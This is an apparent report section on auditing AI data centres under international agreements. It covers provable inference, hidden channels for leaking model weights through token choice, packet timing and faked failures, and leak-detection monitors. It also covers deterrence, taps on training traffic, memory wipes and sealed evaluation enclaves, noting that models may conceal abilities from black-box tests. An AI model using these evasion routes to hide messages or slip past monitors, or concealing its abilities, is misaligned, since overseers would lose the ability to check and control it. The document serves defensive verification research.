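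Proofs have since become much faster to produce. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that it tested on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters that uses about 17 billion of them for each token. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), FlashProve processes about 110 tokens a second on one H100 GPU. A proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 17 seconds. According to Anthropic's figures in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model.

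*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that handles longer texts. The system proved a 32-billion-parameter model's computation over 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for 6.4 cents. Per parameter and token, that is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM, although Sable ran on a newer GPU.

| | zkLLM | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters used per token | 13 billion | About 17 billion | 32 billion |
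| Tokens per proof | 2,048 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
| Time per proof on one GPU | 803 seconds | About 9 seconds | 92.5 seconds |
| GPU time for 3,000 proofs | 28 days | About 8 hours | About 3 days |
| Hides the weights | Yes | Yes | No |

At Sable's price, 3,000 proofs would cost about $190. A proof still takes 41 to 50 times as long as the computation it covers when using Sable, and 72 to 94 times as long when using FlashProve. This overhead rules out proving every reply but matters little for a sample.

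The larger obstacle is that both systems prove replies from a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. Commercial services use ordinary rounded arithmetic, and their replies often differ from that version's. *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that none of 192 ordinary replies matched FlashProve's version at every token. An operator would therefore have to serve customers with the whole-number model. Solberg found that Sable's version agreed with the original on the most likely token at 86% of positions. With newer models, it scored within two percentage points of the original on two standard tests.

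FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens, but the average request in the OpenRouter data has about 6,000, including the reply. By default, FlashProve checks only one token per request, although an optional setting checks the whole reply against a looser standard. Sable covers the whole reply, including the random choices, but each proof reveals a little about the model. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights, and an auditor making 3,000 checks a day would collect that many in a week. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public.

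Other researchers are trying to avoid the whole-number model. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes checking that each operation stayed within its permitted rounding error, and proving only a random selection of operations. In tests on five models, this method rejected none of about 3.8 million honest results. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) presents a much faster scheme, in which the operator commits to all of a model's internal numbers in about six milliseconds and later reveals a random few. Its security depends on an assumption about how models behave, so it gives a weaker guarantee than a full proof.

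An auditor would still need the sealed environment even if an exact proof took little compute. Checking a FlashProve proof requires the request and the reply, which contain customer text that the operator has promised to protect. The environment could check the proof on an ordinary processor, without the model's weights or a fast untrusted machine. But it would still have to match the text to the gateway's hash and screen it for forbidden uses, unless somebody built a proof that covered those steps too.

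## What could still pass unseen

A reply can match its hash, come from the declared model and break no rule, yet still carry a hidden message. Cankaya and colleagues think trying to stop every bit from leaking out of a cluster is probably futile, because the attacker has the advantage at very low rates. They aim instead to keep leaks so slow that the results of hidden work can't get out in useful amounts.

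How slow is slow enough depends on the results. At 5,000 bits a second (5 kbit/s), a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take more than three years to leave:

5.6 × 10^11 bits ÷ 5,000 bits a second ≈ 1.1 × 10^8 seconds, or about 3.5 years

For example, MIRI's survey *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) proposes tolerating side channels that carry a few kilobits a second. That rate would be too slow for training runs in which distant chips constantly exchange updates. MIRI also published Cankaya's system overview.

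Text takes up much less room than a model. The same 5 kbit/s adds up to 54 megabytes a day, enough for 270,000 social media posts of 200 characters, so a limit that keeps a model inside could still let out a covert influence campaign. A yes-or-no answer would get through almost any limit. To catch hidden work with such small results, the auditor has to look for the computation itself, for example by tapping internal traffic or accounting for chip time. Cankaya leaves open how much evasion would matter, and in the research note on network taps calls for a more rigorous analysis of what hidden work remains possible at a given leak rate.

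The table lists the routes that remain despite the active warden, including those that bypass the gateway.

| Route | Estimated capacity | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in model outputs | Up to 40 million bits a second | Reproducible inference |
| Number of packets in each time window | Up to 1,900 bits a second per link | A fixed number for each connection |
| Order of packets from different connections | Potentially very high, with no published figure | A fixed order |
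| Faked hardware failures | About 1,000 bits a day | Screening for unusual failure rates |
| Physical signals around the gateway | A few thousand bits a second if the defences work | Shielding, jamming, sensors and inspection |
| Messages hidden in incoming data | No limit | None yet |

### Variation in model outputs

A language model often has several reasonable next tokens to choose from, so whoever controls the choice can encode data in ordinary-looking text. If the auditor's rerun has to tolerate rounding differences, they can still do this by making only choices that rounding could explain.

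Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, calculated how much data a thief who has taken over a company's server could hide in a model's replies to smuggle out its weights. They generated replies to 500 prompts from a public collection of chats, using four models of 3 to 30 billion parameters, and counted the tokens that a checker would accept at each position. The thief can send nothing at a position where the checker accepts only one token, and one bit where it accepts two. The total is an upper limit on what any hidden code could carry.

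For the largest model, the limit was below 0.5% of what the thief could send without a check. That model has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, so an unchecked token can carry about 17 bits. Cankaya and colleagues therefore put the remaining leak at roughly 0.1 bits per token and apply it to a cluster of 200,000 processors, each producing 2,000 tokens a second:

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 4 × 10^7 bits a second, or 40 Mbit/s

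A one-terabyte model contains 8 × 10^12 bits, so it could leave in 200,000 seconds, or about 2.3 days. Rinberg and colleagues calculated more than 200 days for a model of the same size, but they assumed a site that sends out only about a terabyte a day. Without any check, the larger cluster's tokens could carry about 73 terabytes a day.

The estimate of 2.3 days assumes that every processor serves users all the time, that the operator controls every reply, and that the hidden code reaches the theoretical limit. Rinberg and colleagues expect real leaks to be much smaller. But leaks could also be larger than estimated, because the researchers used ordinary prompts and don't know how much more data an attacker could hide by choosing prompts carefully.

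The speed of a leak also determines whether anyone can stop it. Rinberg and colleagues distinguish leaks that finish before people can react, leaks that last days or weeks, and leaks so slow that the model may have lost its value by the end. To stop a leak that takes 2.3 days, the auditor would have to check records and respond almost immediately. An auditor who challenged month-old hashes might prove the violation, but only after the whole model had leaked.

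### Detecting patient leaks

A patient attacker may leave too little evidence in any one token to justify an alarm. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, built a monitor that combines evidence from many replies. It first estimates how often honest replies contain mismatches that rounding errors cannot easily explain. Its score starts at 1, rises when such mismatches are more frequent than expected, and falls when they aren't. The monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches 200. The chance of a false alarm is at most 1% however long the monitor runs, as long as the model, the software and the mix of prompts stay the same.

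In tests on 1,000 simulated streams of 250 replies for each of four models, the monitor caught an attacker who didn't know the seed in every stream, typically after 6 to 14 replies. An alarm based on Rinberg and colleagues' rule for single tokens never caught this attacker and went off in every matching honest stream.

An attacker who knows the seed can make the altered tokens look more like rounding errors. This case is more relevant to an audit because an operator knows its own seeds. On Qwen3-32B, the monitor caught a leak of about 0.026 bits per token in every stream, after a median of 85 replies. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it never caught a leak of 0.030 bits per token. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model. The two models of this kind in the study produced three to four times as many honest mismatches per token as the other two, which makes altered tokens harder to detect. Ortega-Fernandez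 and colleagues caution that four models are too few to show that the mixture-of-experts design causes the difference.

At 0.03 bits per token, the 200,000-processor cluster would leak 12 Mbit/s, enough to send out the one-terabyte model in about eight days. It would produce far more than 250 replies in that time, but the extra replies would help the monitor only if the leak raised the number of suspicious mismatches above the level expected from an honest cluster.

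### Reproducible inference

The most direct remedy is to remove the variation. If the auditor can demand an exact match, as in Cankaya's tests described earlier, any altered token will fail the check. Cankaya and colleagues also cite software that DeepSeek released in April 2026, which makes a large mixture-of-experts model reproducible, apparently with little loss of speed. The seeds would have to come from a source that the operator cannot influence, such as the coin-flip protocol.

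With exact matching, random checks would be enough to catch a large leak. If the operator replaced whole replies with encoded data at the full 17 bits per token, a one-terabyte model would fill about 1.4% of one day's tokens. Checking 3,000 random replies that day would find about 40 false ones. Spreading the leak over 100 days would make false replies a hundred times rarer, but the auditor would make a hundred times as many checks over that time and could still expect to find about 40. But a small secret, such as an encryption key, fits into a single reply, which the sample would almost certainly miss.

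Two papers also suggest, but do not test, ways to reduce the variation without matching every bit. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that when several tokens are plausible, the software could choose by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order. Cankaya and colleagues suggest that the warden could add just enough noise to the model's scores to drown out rounding differences, and then choose the token. Each token would need a round trip to the warden, which they estimate would add microseconds to a step of about 30 milliseconds.

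### Timing and failures

The warden's buffer hides the exact timing of packets, but the operator can still signal by varying the number of packets in each 10-millisecond window. A 100-gigabit-per-second link can send up to about 625,000 small packets per window, so their number can convey up to 19 bits, or 1.9 kbit/s. The order of packets is a bigger problem because the operator controls all the connections they come from. The warden could give each connection a fixed number of packets per window and always send them in the same order. The operator could then signal only by opening and closing connections, which would carry far less.

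Hardware failures can also carry information, because an operator could fake one and choose where a reply breaks off. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the normal failure rate from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model, which suffered 419 interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 chips. At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 chips would have about 96 failures a day. If replies can be up to 8,000 tokens long, the point where one stops conveys at most 13 bits:

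96 × 13 ≈ 1,250 bits a day

Variation in model outputs could carry that much in about 30 millionths of a second. An operator who faked ten times as many failures would still send only about 1.5 kilobytes a day, and the auditor could find the excess in the hashed records. If that were still too much, the warden could interrupt some replies at random, which would make real signals unreliable but also annoy customers. The failure rate is only a rough guide, because Cankaya and colleagues found no figures for clusters that serve users.

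### Messages going in

The gateway design does not limit hidden messages in the data that enters the cluster. The warden cleans the packet headers in both directions, but customers can write anything in a prompt and attach any image or file. The gateway could in principle reword prompts without changing their meaning. Cankaya and colleagues leave this to future work because rewording could make the model's answers worse.

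An accomplice could send instructions to a hidden program inside the cluster. The gateway would hash the incoming data and the operator would have to keep it, but an auditor who later examined it might see only an ordinary request. Most hidden work would be of little use unless its results could get out, so the limits on outgoing leaks also provide some protection against this.

### The building as a barrier

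Signals can also leave without passing through the gateway, for example as radio waves or sound, or through power cables and cooling water. MIRI bases its defences on the Shannon–Hartley theorem, which gives the highest possible rate for any such route:

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the rate in bits per second, B is the bandwidth in hertz, and S/N is the ratio of signal power to noise power. Shielding weakens the signal, and jamming adds noise. Sensors force a sender to keep its signal weak, and inspectors look for hidden transmitters. To limit a one-gigahertz band to 1 kbit/s, these defences would have to make the signal about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise. Some existing enclosures weaken radio signals far more than that, but AI racks need openings for air, power and cables.

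MIRI thinks such defences can limit leaks to a few kilobits a second, but it bases this on a three-week literature survey rather than tests. It expects states to want a prototype that experts have tried to defeat. It estimates that the materials would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for a group of eight racks, or at most about 0.5% of the racks' value, excluding guards and inspections.

The limit also has to apply to the whole site. A cluster of 200,000 chips, at 72 chips per rack, would have about 350 groups of eight racks. If every group leaked 5 kbit/s, that would be enough to copy out the 70-billion-parameter model in under four days. Until inference is reproducible, even a perfectly sealed building would achieve little, because the model's replies could carry 8,000 times as much data as a 5 kbit/s leak.

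### When the fear of getting caught is enough

Since some cheating will always remain possible, these designs rely on deterrence. Cankaya borrowed the idea of a covert adversary from Aumann and Lindell's cryptography paper, *Security Against Covert Adversaries*. Cryptographers had mostly planned either for participants who follow the rules but try to learn secrets, or for participants who will do anything. Protection against the second kind was usually too slow for practical use. Aumann and Lindell proposed a guarantee that faster protocols could meet, in which an attempt to cheat may succeed but the honest side will detect it with at least a known probability. That probability is 50% in their basic protocol and 90% in a less efficient version.

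In Cankaya's version for audits, deterrence requires that the chance of detection times the loss if caught exceed the expected gain. If an operator would gain $1 billion by cheating and lose $5 billion if caught, any chance of detection above 20% should deter it. The chance of being caught also grows over time, so a 20% chance each month becomes 93% over a year. MIRI points out that this reverses the usual problem in computer security, where the defender loses after a single mistake.

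Even a high risk of detection may not deter a state that expects a lasting military advantage from one hidden training run, especially if it expects to gain that advantage before anyone can punish it.

Deterrence also weakens when detection doesn't lead to punishment. Aumann and Lindell require that their protocols flag only participants who cheated, but an AI audit can't guarantee that, because a failed check may come from a software error or a cosmic ray. If the operator in the example could convincingly blame malfunctions for half of the detections, a 20% chance of detection would mean only a 10% chance of punishment, and cheating would be worthwhile. But an auditor who treated every fault as a violation would soon destroy the agreement. Cankaya cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons as a warning against escalating on ambiguous evidence, and wants both sides to learn the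 system's typical false alarms through testing before they rely on it.

An operator can also build a copy of the monitoring system and practise evading it in secret. Five independent defences that each catch 30% of attempts would together catch 83%, but an operator who has rehearsed will use only a method that got past all five. Cankaya still considers this difficult, because the method has to defeat every layer at once each time. The operator also can't learn from rehearsal which records the auditor will pick at random. MIRI suggests keeping the sensitivity of some sensors secret, which would make an accurate copy harder to build. But the operator needs to inspect those sensors to check that they don't leak its secrets.

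Finally, penalties deter only those who would suffer them. Rinberg and colleagues consider a thief who has broken into the operator's server and loses nothing if the auditor punishes the operator. Against such a thief, the operator and the auditor both depend on the limit on how much data the channel can carry.

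## Auditing training as opposed to model use

The gateway designs suit a cluster that serves users. Requests enter and replies leave through the gateway, and an auditor can repeat the small computation that produced each reply. Training does not produce such request-reply pairs. Suppose a cluster spends twenty days training a model with 70 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text. At 17 bits per token, the text is about 21 terabytes and could enter over a 100-gigabit-per-second link in under half an hour. The finished weights, at two bytes per parameter, are 140 gigabytes and could leave over the same link in eleven seconds. For the rest of the twenty days, little more than commands and progress reports may cross the boundary.

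### What the boundary record shows about a run

Cankaya points out that the operator's instructions, inputs and results all have to cross the edge of the data centre. In theory, capturing and screening that traffic perfectly would make every other tap unnecessary. But for a training run, the hashes cover only the inputs and outputs of one very long calculation. Once the operator produces the data behind them, the auditor knows which text and code went in and which weights came out, but not whether the chips used all of the text, or whether the weights came from it at all. Each training step starts from the result of the previous one, so an auditor with only the inputs and outputs would have to repeat the whole run to find out. Data already on the cluster's disks when engineers installed the gateway has no hash.

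The record is better at revealing an undeclared export. A training cluster sends out so little data that an unexplained 140-gigabyte transfer would stand out, whereas the 100,000-chip serving cluster from the earlier examples sends that much every 3.5 seconds. But an operator could pass off a forbidden model as the declared one, or keep it inside the cluster. If the operator used the hidden model to answer customers from there, spot checks would catch it, because the declared model would not reproduce the replies. If the operator's own researchers used it there and sent out only short findings, the record would contain very little evidence of this.

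### The data exchanged in one training step

Most of the missing evidence is on the internal links. Large training runs usually put a copy of the model on each of many groups of chips. Each group processes different text and calculates how each parameter should change. The groups then average these numbers, called gradients, over the internal links before the next step.

Scher and Thiergart estimate this traffic for Meta's Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion parameters. Each group sends one gradient per parameter and receives the averages back, which at two bytes per number comes to about 131 gigabytes a second in each direction. The same method gives, for one step of the 70-billion-parameter model:

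7 × 10^10 parameters × 2 bytes = 1.4 × 10^11 bytes, or 140 gigabytes each way

*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* gives ten seconds as a reasonable order of magnitude for the length of a step. At that length, each group needs 14 gigabytes (112 gigabits) a second. The table compares this with boundary traffic, assuming a run with 64 groups of 128 chips.

| Traffic | Gigabits a second in each direction |
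|---|---|
| One group during training | 112 |
| All 64 groups during training | About 7,200 |
| Capacity of a typical boundary link | 100 |
| 256 chips serving text to users (outgoing only) | 0.77 |

Together, the groups send about nine terabytes per step, which would take twelve minutes over a boundary link. The text a group reads is far smaller, at about two megabytes per million tokens.

### A perimeter around the whole run

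One response is to draw a perimeter wide enough to contain all of this traffic. For model use, Cankaya suggests perimeters as small as a few hundred chips, since the heavy traffic within one copy of a model can stay inside. A training perimeter may have to enclose the whole cluster. The gateway remains cheap because it handles only the traffic that crosses the perimeter, but a perimeter around 8,192 chips leaves room for a hidden training run beside the declared one. Small perimeters make this harder because chips in different groups could not train together without sending gradients through a gateway.

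A run spread over several sites does not fit inside any single perimeter. Suppose two sites share the 70-billion-parameter run, and each averages its own gradients before exchanging them. The exchange still needs 112 gigabits a second each way. Over twenty days, each site would send about 24 petabytes, enough to fill about 860 of the disks priced earlier, which would cost €430,000. An honest operator could afford that, and the auditor would get a regular record of the run's progress from the hashes.

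Newer training methods need far less communication. In DiLoCo, for example, each site trains alone for many steps before the sites combine their changes. Scher and Thiergart think this can probably make exchanges at least 100 times rarer, and that compression can make each one about 100 times smaller. They call the combined 10,000-fold reduction a rough estimate, partly because the compression result came from adjusting existing models and the DiLoCo tests used small ones. If it held, the example's traffic would fall from 14 gigabytes a second to 1.4 megabytes a second.

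The exchange would be easy to record but also easier to hide, because it is only 0.0035% of what the 100,000-chip serving cluster sends out. If the operator disguised it as ordinary traffic, 3,000 random checks a day would have about a 10% chance of catching it each day, or 88% over the twenty days. The operator could lower the risk of detection by hiding it in the wording of model replies. The exchange needs about 11 million bits a second, and replies from a large serving cluster could leak up to 40 million by the earlier estimate.

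Scher and Thiergart also warn that sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large training run. An agreement that exempts smaller data centres would not prevent this.

### Taps on storage and processor links

The other response is to tap the internal links. Cankaya would start with those between the chips and the disks, which carry the data the chips read and the weights they load or save. Hashing all of this traffic looks feasible, at an estimated 0.3 to 0.5% of the cost of the data centre. The traffic comes in bursts, so several groups of chips can share hashing equipment if their bursts don't all coincide. DeepSeek's storage system, for example, peaks at about 40 gigabytes a second but averages about three.

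Taps on the links between processors would cost an estimated 0.2 to 1.5% of a data centre's cost, depending on how deep in the network they sit. For one like Colossus 1, that is between $19 million and $140 million, compared with less than $1 million for the boundary. Neither estimate comes from an installed system.

There is too much traffic to record in full. Cankaya calculates that the links leading out of a single 256-chip unit can carry 204.8 terabits a second. At full load, a day's traffic would fill about 79,000 disks costing €40 million in total, while the unit costs about $12 million. Hashing everything doesn't help, because the operator would still have to keep the data or recreate it exactly.

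Cankaya therefore proposes random sampling. Splitters on every link between units would feed an optical switch, which would connect one randomly chosen link at a time to a processor. Sampling 0.01% of the traffic produces about 20 gigabits a second, which a single FPGA can handle. The equipment would cost about $25,000 per unit, or 0.2% of the unit's price. Every link needs a splitter because an operator would route hidden work over any link without one.

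Auditors can learn a lot from a small sample because a block of gradients depends on both the training text and the model's current state. The tap could store the sampled block and send only its hash through the outbound channel. The operator would label the block with its job, layer and training step. An auditing environment could then recompute the block from the nearest saved copy of the weights.

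These taps miss traffic that never reaches their level of the network. Inside many racks, the chips communicate over copper, and an optical splitter can't copy those signals. Tapping copper would need help from the equipment makers and, by Cankaya's estimate, at least a year of preparation before manufacturing. Google's largest groups contain more than 9,000 chips, so a frontier training run could finish inside one group without sending any traffic through a tap placed between groups. Splitters also weaken the signal. Cankaya infers from Meta's data on its own optical links that diverting even a tenth of the light would measurably increase failures across a large fleet.

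### Limiting bandwidth so that only model use works

If an agreement bans large-scale training on certain chips, the auditor may not need to record their traffic. It could instead rely on the slow links between groups of 128 chips mentioned earlier. Scher and Thiergart would limit these links to one megabit (125 kilobytes) a second in each direction, and they calculated that a group serving the 405-billion-parameter model needs at most about 85 kilobytes a second.

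In July 2026, Sarbakysh and Moskvin published a small test of the idea. They connected two servers, each with two NVIDIA A100 GPUs, by a 100-gigabit link and measured the traffic every 15 seconds. For training, they fine-tuned two language models, one with 8 billion parameters and one mixture-of-experts model, and for model use, they generated text, images and short videos. To imitate an operator trying to evade the limit, they also trained the 8-billion-parameter model with DiLoCo, exchanging updates only every 500 steps.

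| Workload | Megabytes a second between the servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2,000–3,000 on average |
| DiLoCo training | Bursts of 150–200, with nothing in between |
| Generating images | Peaks of about 0.7 |
| Generating text | About 0.01 |

An alarm set at one megabyte a second separated training from model use in every case, including DiLoCo. Sarbakysh and Moskvin conclude that a hard limit at the same rate would stop the forbidden runs from finishing in a reasonable time. Their figures support this for ordinary training, which exchanged more than 10 terabytes and would need at least 116 days to do so under that limit. But the DiLoCo run exchanged only about 100 gigabytes, which would take 28 hours.

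The margin could be much smaller for a more determined operator. With both of Scher and Thiergart's reductions, the 70-billion-parameter run would exchange 1.4 gigabytes every 1,000 seconds. At one megabyte a second, each exchange would take 1,400 seconds, so the twenty-day run would take only 28 days if the chips kept computing during the exchanges. A second alarm in the test, set at two gigabytes an hour, would detect this, but the operator could avoid triggering it by stretching the run to about 50 days. Staying under Scher and Thiergart's stricter limit would take more than 220 days.

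Other kinds of training may not need much bandwidth. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a task and learns from the successful ones, so most of the work looks like ordinary model use. A method called LoRA trains only a small fraction of the weights, so it exchanges far fewer gradients. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested neither. A bandwidth limit between groups also does not stop training that is small enough to fit inside one group.

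Honest operators would sometimes have to exceed the limit, for example to load a model. At one megabit a second, loading the 405-billion-parameter model would take about 75 days. Scher and Thiergart suggest opening a fast connection occasionally, perhaps every 48 hours. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest passing the weights through a server that the auditor trusts, which would check them before they reach the chips.

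The outbound channel would carry very little, perhaps hourly byte counts or a weekly statement that no link exceeded its limit. Making these reports trustworthy is difficult. The prototype runs on the operator's own machines, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe it as trivially easy to fake. A real system would need tamper-resistant equipment and a way to rule out other connections between the groups. Even then, it could show only that large-scale training was unlikely. An operator that is allowed to train and must prove what it trained needs a different kind of check.

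### Saved weights and repeated segments

Shavit proposed weight snapshots in 2023 for such a check. The idea builds on proof-of-learning, earlier research into how someone can prove that they trained a model.

Saved weights divide a training run into pieces that an auditor can sample. The operator would hash the weights every 100 steps and send the hashes out through the gateway. The auditor would later pick two consecutive snapshots. The auditing environment would start from the earlier one, repeat the 100 steps with the recorded text, and check whether the resulting weights matched the later snapshot.

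For the twenty-day run, this takes 1,728 hashes, or about 55 kilobytes. The weights would stay on site and fill nine disks. An exact repeat also needs the optimiser's state (the running averages that training software uses to adjust each parameter), which can be several times larger than the weights.

Repeating the work is harder than storing it. One segment of 100 steps takes 8,192 chips about 17 minutes, so a single rack of 72 similar chips would need about 32 hours to repeat it. Saving the weights at every step would let the auditor check a single step in about 19 minutes, but the weights alone would fill 860 disks.

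The repeat also has to reproduce the rounding of the original run. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) reports that making training exactly repeatable slowed it by 1.6% with texts of 2,048 tokens and by 8.2% with texts of 8,192, measured on eight H100 GPUs training a 7-billion-parameter model. Some large runs also split individual layers among the chips in a server. Existing repeatable methods for combining the chips' results reduce bandwidth by at least 64%, and the paper proposes writing new software to avoid this.

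Matching segments show that the declared run took place. The cluster could also have done other work, so the auditor has to account for the remaining chip time and memory.

### Memory challenges and wipes

A hidden training run has to keep its weights somewhere. In a memory challenge, the auditor asks a machine for data it should be holding and measures how quickly it answers. Cankaya describes two uses. The auditor can ask for random pieces of the declared model to confirm that it is in memory, or have the operator fill the memory with random-looking data to show there is no room for anything else. The second use, a memory wipe, overwrites whatever the machine held before.

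Amodo has begun testing wipes, and samdorey's *Memory Wipes* explains the method. The auditor sends a short random seed, from which the machine calculates enough data to fill its memory, with each piece depending on earlier ones. The auditor then asks for pieces from random locations and allows about one millisecond for each answer. In that time the test server's processor can compute about 40,900 hashes, but recreating a missing piece takes at least 65,536. The machine can therefore answer in time only if it stored the piece.

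Amodo first tried this on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, and wiped more than 1,900 of its 2,000 megabytes of memory. It later ran tests on a server with H200 GPUs, and estimates from them that wiping one tray of NVIDIA's newer GB200 system would take about 43 minutes, not counting disks. A weekly wipe of that length would use about 0.4% of the machine's time. Disks are much slower, with a one-terabyte drive taking about an hour and 35 minutes to fill. The 15 terabytes in a GB200 system could take more than a day.

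All of the cluster's memory has to be full at the same moment, or the operator could move hidden data from one machine to another during the wipe. Some memory must also hold the wiping software. samdorey expects this to take less than one gibibyte (about 1.07 gigabytes), which is negligible on a single machine. But if every tray had a full gibibyte to spare, about 130 trays could hold the weights of the 70-billion-parameter model.

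The channel would have to carry only a seed, a list of locations and the answers. With 32-byte answers, 3,000 challenges would produce less than 100 kilobytes. The deadline is a bigger problem, because light in a fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. An auditor more than 100 kilometres away could not receive an answer in time, however quickly the machine replied. A device on the site would therefore have to issue the challenges and send out the result. It would also need its own connection to the cluster, because the inward diode described earlier deliberately leads only to the auditing environment. According to Cankaya, nobody has yet shown that such a device can determine over a network whether data came from one server's memory or another's.

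### Proving a training run without revealing it

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to use a zero-knowledge proof instead of having the auditor repeat the training. Before the run, the operator commits to its training data, starting weights and a private description of the model and procedure. During the run, the chips hash six sets of intermediate numbers in every layer at every step. Taps between the servers separately hash the gradients and other messages, so that the operator can't invent a consistent set of records for a run that never happened.

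When the auditor challenges a step, the operator repeats it on its own chips and proves that randomly chosen results match the earlier hashes. The proof covers the ordinary rounded arithmetic that the chips performed, whereas FlashProve and Sable require a whole-number version of the model. It can also include a running total of the computing used, so an operator could prove that a run stayed below a legal threshold, such as the 10^25 operations in the EU's AI Act, without revealing the model's design.

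The scheme would add an estimated 2 to 10% to the cost of training the 405-billion-parameter Llama model, mostly because the training must be exactly repeatable. Proving one complete step would take 1,024 GPUs about seven hours and cost about $14,000, while proving a single operation would cost about $12. The suggested mix of 10,610 challenges would cost $326,000, or about 0.33% of a $100 million training budget.

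Each proof would be about 200 kilobytes, whatever the size of the computation, so all 10,610 proofs would total about two gigabytes. The model has 126 layers, so six 32-byte hashes per layer would add about 24 kilobytes per step, or 2.4 gigabytes over 100,000 steps. A boundary link could carry all the proofs and hashes in under a second.

Except for the measurements of repeatable training, these figures are projections for a system that nobody has built. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a deployable proof of concept is about 36 months away, and list thirteen problems to solve first. The design does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or runs spread over several sites, where different organisations may control the links. It also depends on matching the bytes on a cable to specific numbers in the model, but NVIDIA's communication software doesn't send the data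 in a fixed, documented order.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also expect 100 to 1,000 unnoticed hardware errors in a run of this size, each of which would look identical to deliberate tampering. They consider the proof the greatest risk. Nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass for a complete language model in the arithmetic that GPUs use. Their first target is a model with one million parameters, and they write that a fundamental obstacle at that stage would force them to redesign the protocol.

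## Testing a model inside a sealed environment

Even a perfect record of a training run would not show what the finished model can do. If a law banned models that could help someone build a biological weapon, an auditor would have to examine the model itself. A controlled outbound channel can support this too, because an outside evaluator can send in a test and receive only the agreed results while the weights stay inside the cluster.

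The operator wants to protect its weights, and the evaluator wants to keep its questions secret, because a developer that has seen them can train a model to pass. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) calls this conflict the "mutual privacy problem". Questions can also leak by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence that test data had leaked into the training of roughly half of 31 models.

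### How remote attestation works

Trusted execution environments, or enclaves, are meant to protect both secrets. Trask and colleagues explain that the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip at the factory. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key so that anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

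When an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate key that encrypts everything the enclave keeps in memory. The machine's owner controls the rest of the computer but sees only scrambled data in the enclave's memory. The key disappears when the enclave stops.

Even with encryption, software inside the enclave could leak the data, so the evaluator needs to know which software is running. They can find out through remote attestation. As the enclave loads, each layer of software hashes the next before handing over control, which produces a measurement of the whole stack. The chip then signs a report containing this measurement.

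Suppose an evaluator wants to put 1,000 secret questions to a model. The evaluator first sends a nonce, a random number used only once. The signed report has to contain the same nonce, so the operator can't reuse an old report. The report also contains a public key that the enclave has just created. The evaluator checks the manufacturer's certificates and compares the measurement in the report with the expected value. It can find that value by building the agreed software from public source code and hashing the result. If both checks pass, the evaluator encrypts the questions with the enclave's key, so that only this enclave can read them. The operator makes the same checks before releasing the weights to the enclave.

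Large models also need GPUs. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) explains that NVIDIA's H100 produces its own attestation, which can be bundled with the processor's report, and that the two chips can encrypt the link between them.

### Attestation without an internet connection

An attestation is a signed file, and its signature stays valid whether the file travels over the internet, through a data diode or with a courier. In an isolated cluster, the nonce and the encrypted questions could enter through the inward diode described earlier, if that diode led to the test machine. The attestation could leave by the same outbound link as the hashes. The evaluator would check it on its own computers, which can go online to fetch the manufacturer's latest certificates and security warnings.

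A slow delivery would not expose the questions, because if the enclave had restarted before they arrived, its key would be gone and nobody could read them. But an isolated machine could not use an online service to check attestations. The double-blind tests described below relied on such a service, so they don't show that the offline route works.

The operator also has to treat the report as outgoing data, because malicious software could hide a secret in the enclave's public key, just as it could in the session keys discussed earlier. Allowing only one report per test would limit this leak to a few dozen bytes.

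### Examining a model's internal workings

The simplest tests are black-box tests, in which the evaluator sees only the model's replies. These may miss abilities that a model conceals. Apollo Research (2026) warns that without deeper access, outsiders may soon struggle to verify safety claims about loss of control. Yet *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that external evaluators often get limited access, information and time.

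Alejandro Tlaie Boria of Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has designed a sealed environment for deeper tests. The design, described in *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, builds on Tlaie and Farrell's *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025). It combines enclave hardware with an Evaluation Instrumentation Interface, which gives the evaluator signals from inside the model but not the raw weights, and a governed egress pipeline, which controls what the evaluator can take away.

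McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, list four kinds of access that the interface would provide:

- activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes as it processes text
- steering, which changes those numbers to see how the model's behaviour changes
- expert routing, which shows which parts of a mixture-of-experts model handle each token
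- input gradients, which show how strongly each part of a prompt affects the output

An evaluator could check a model's activations for dangerous knowledge that its developer tried to remove. The model might refuse every question about a toxin even though its activations still differ between correct and incorrect instructions for making it.

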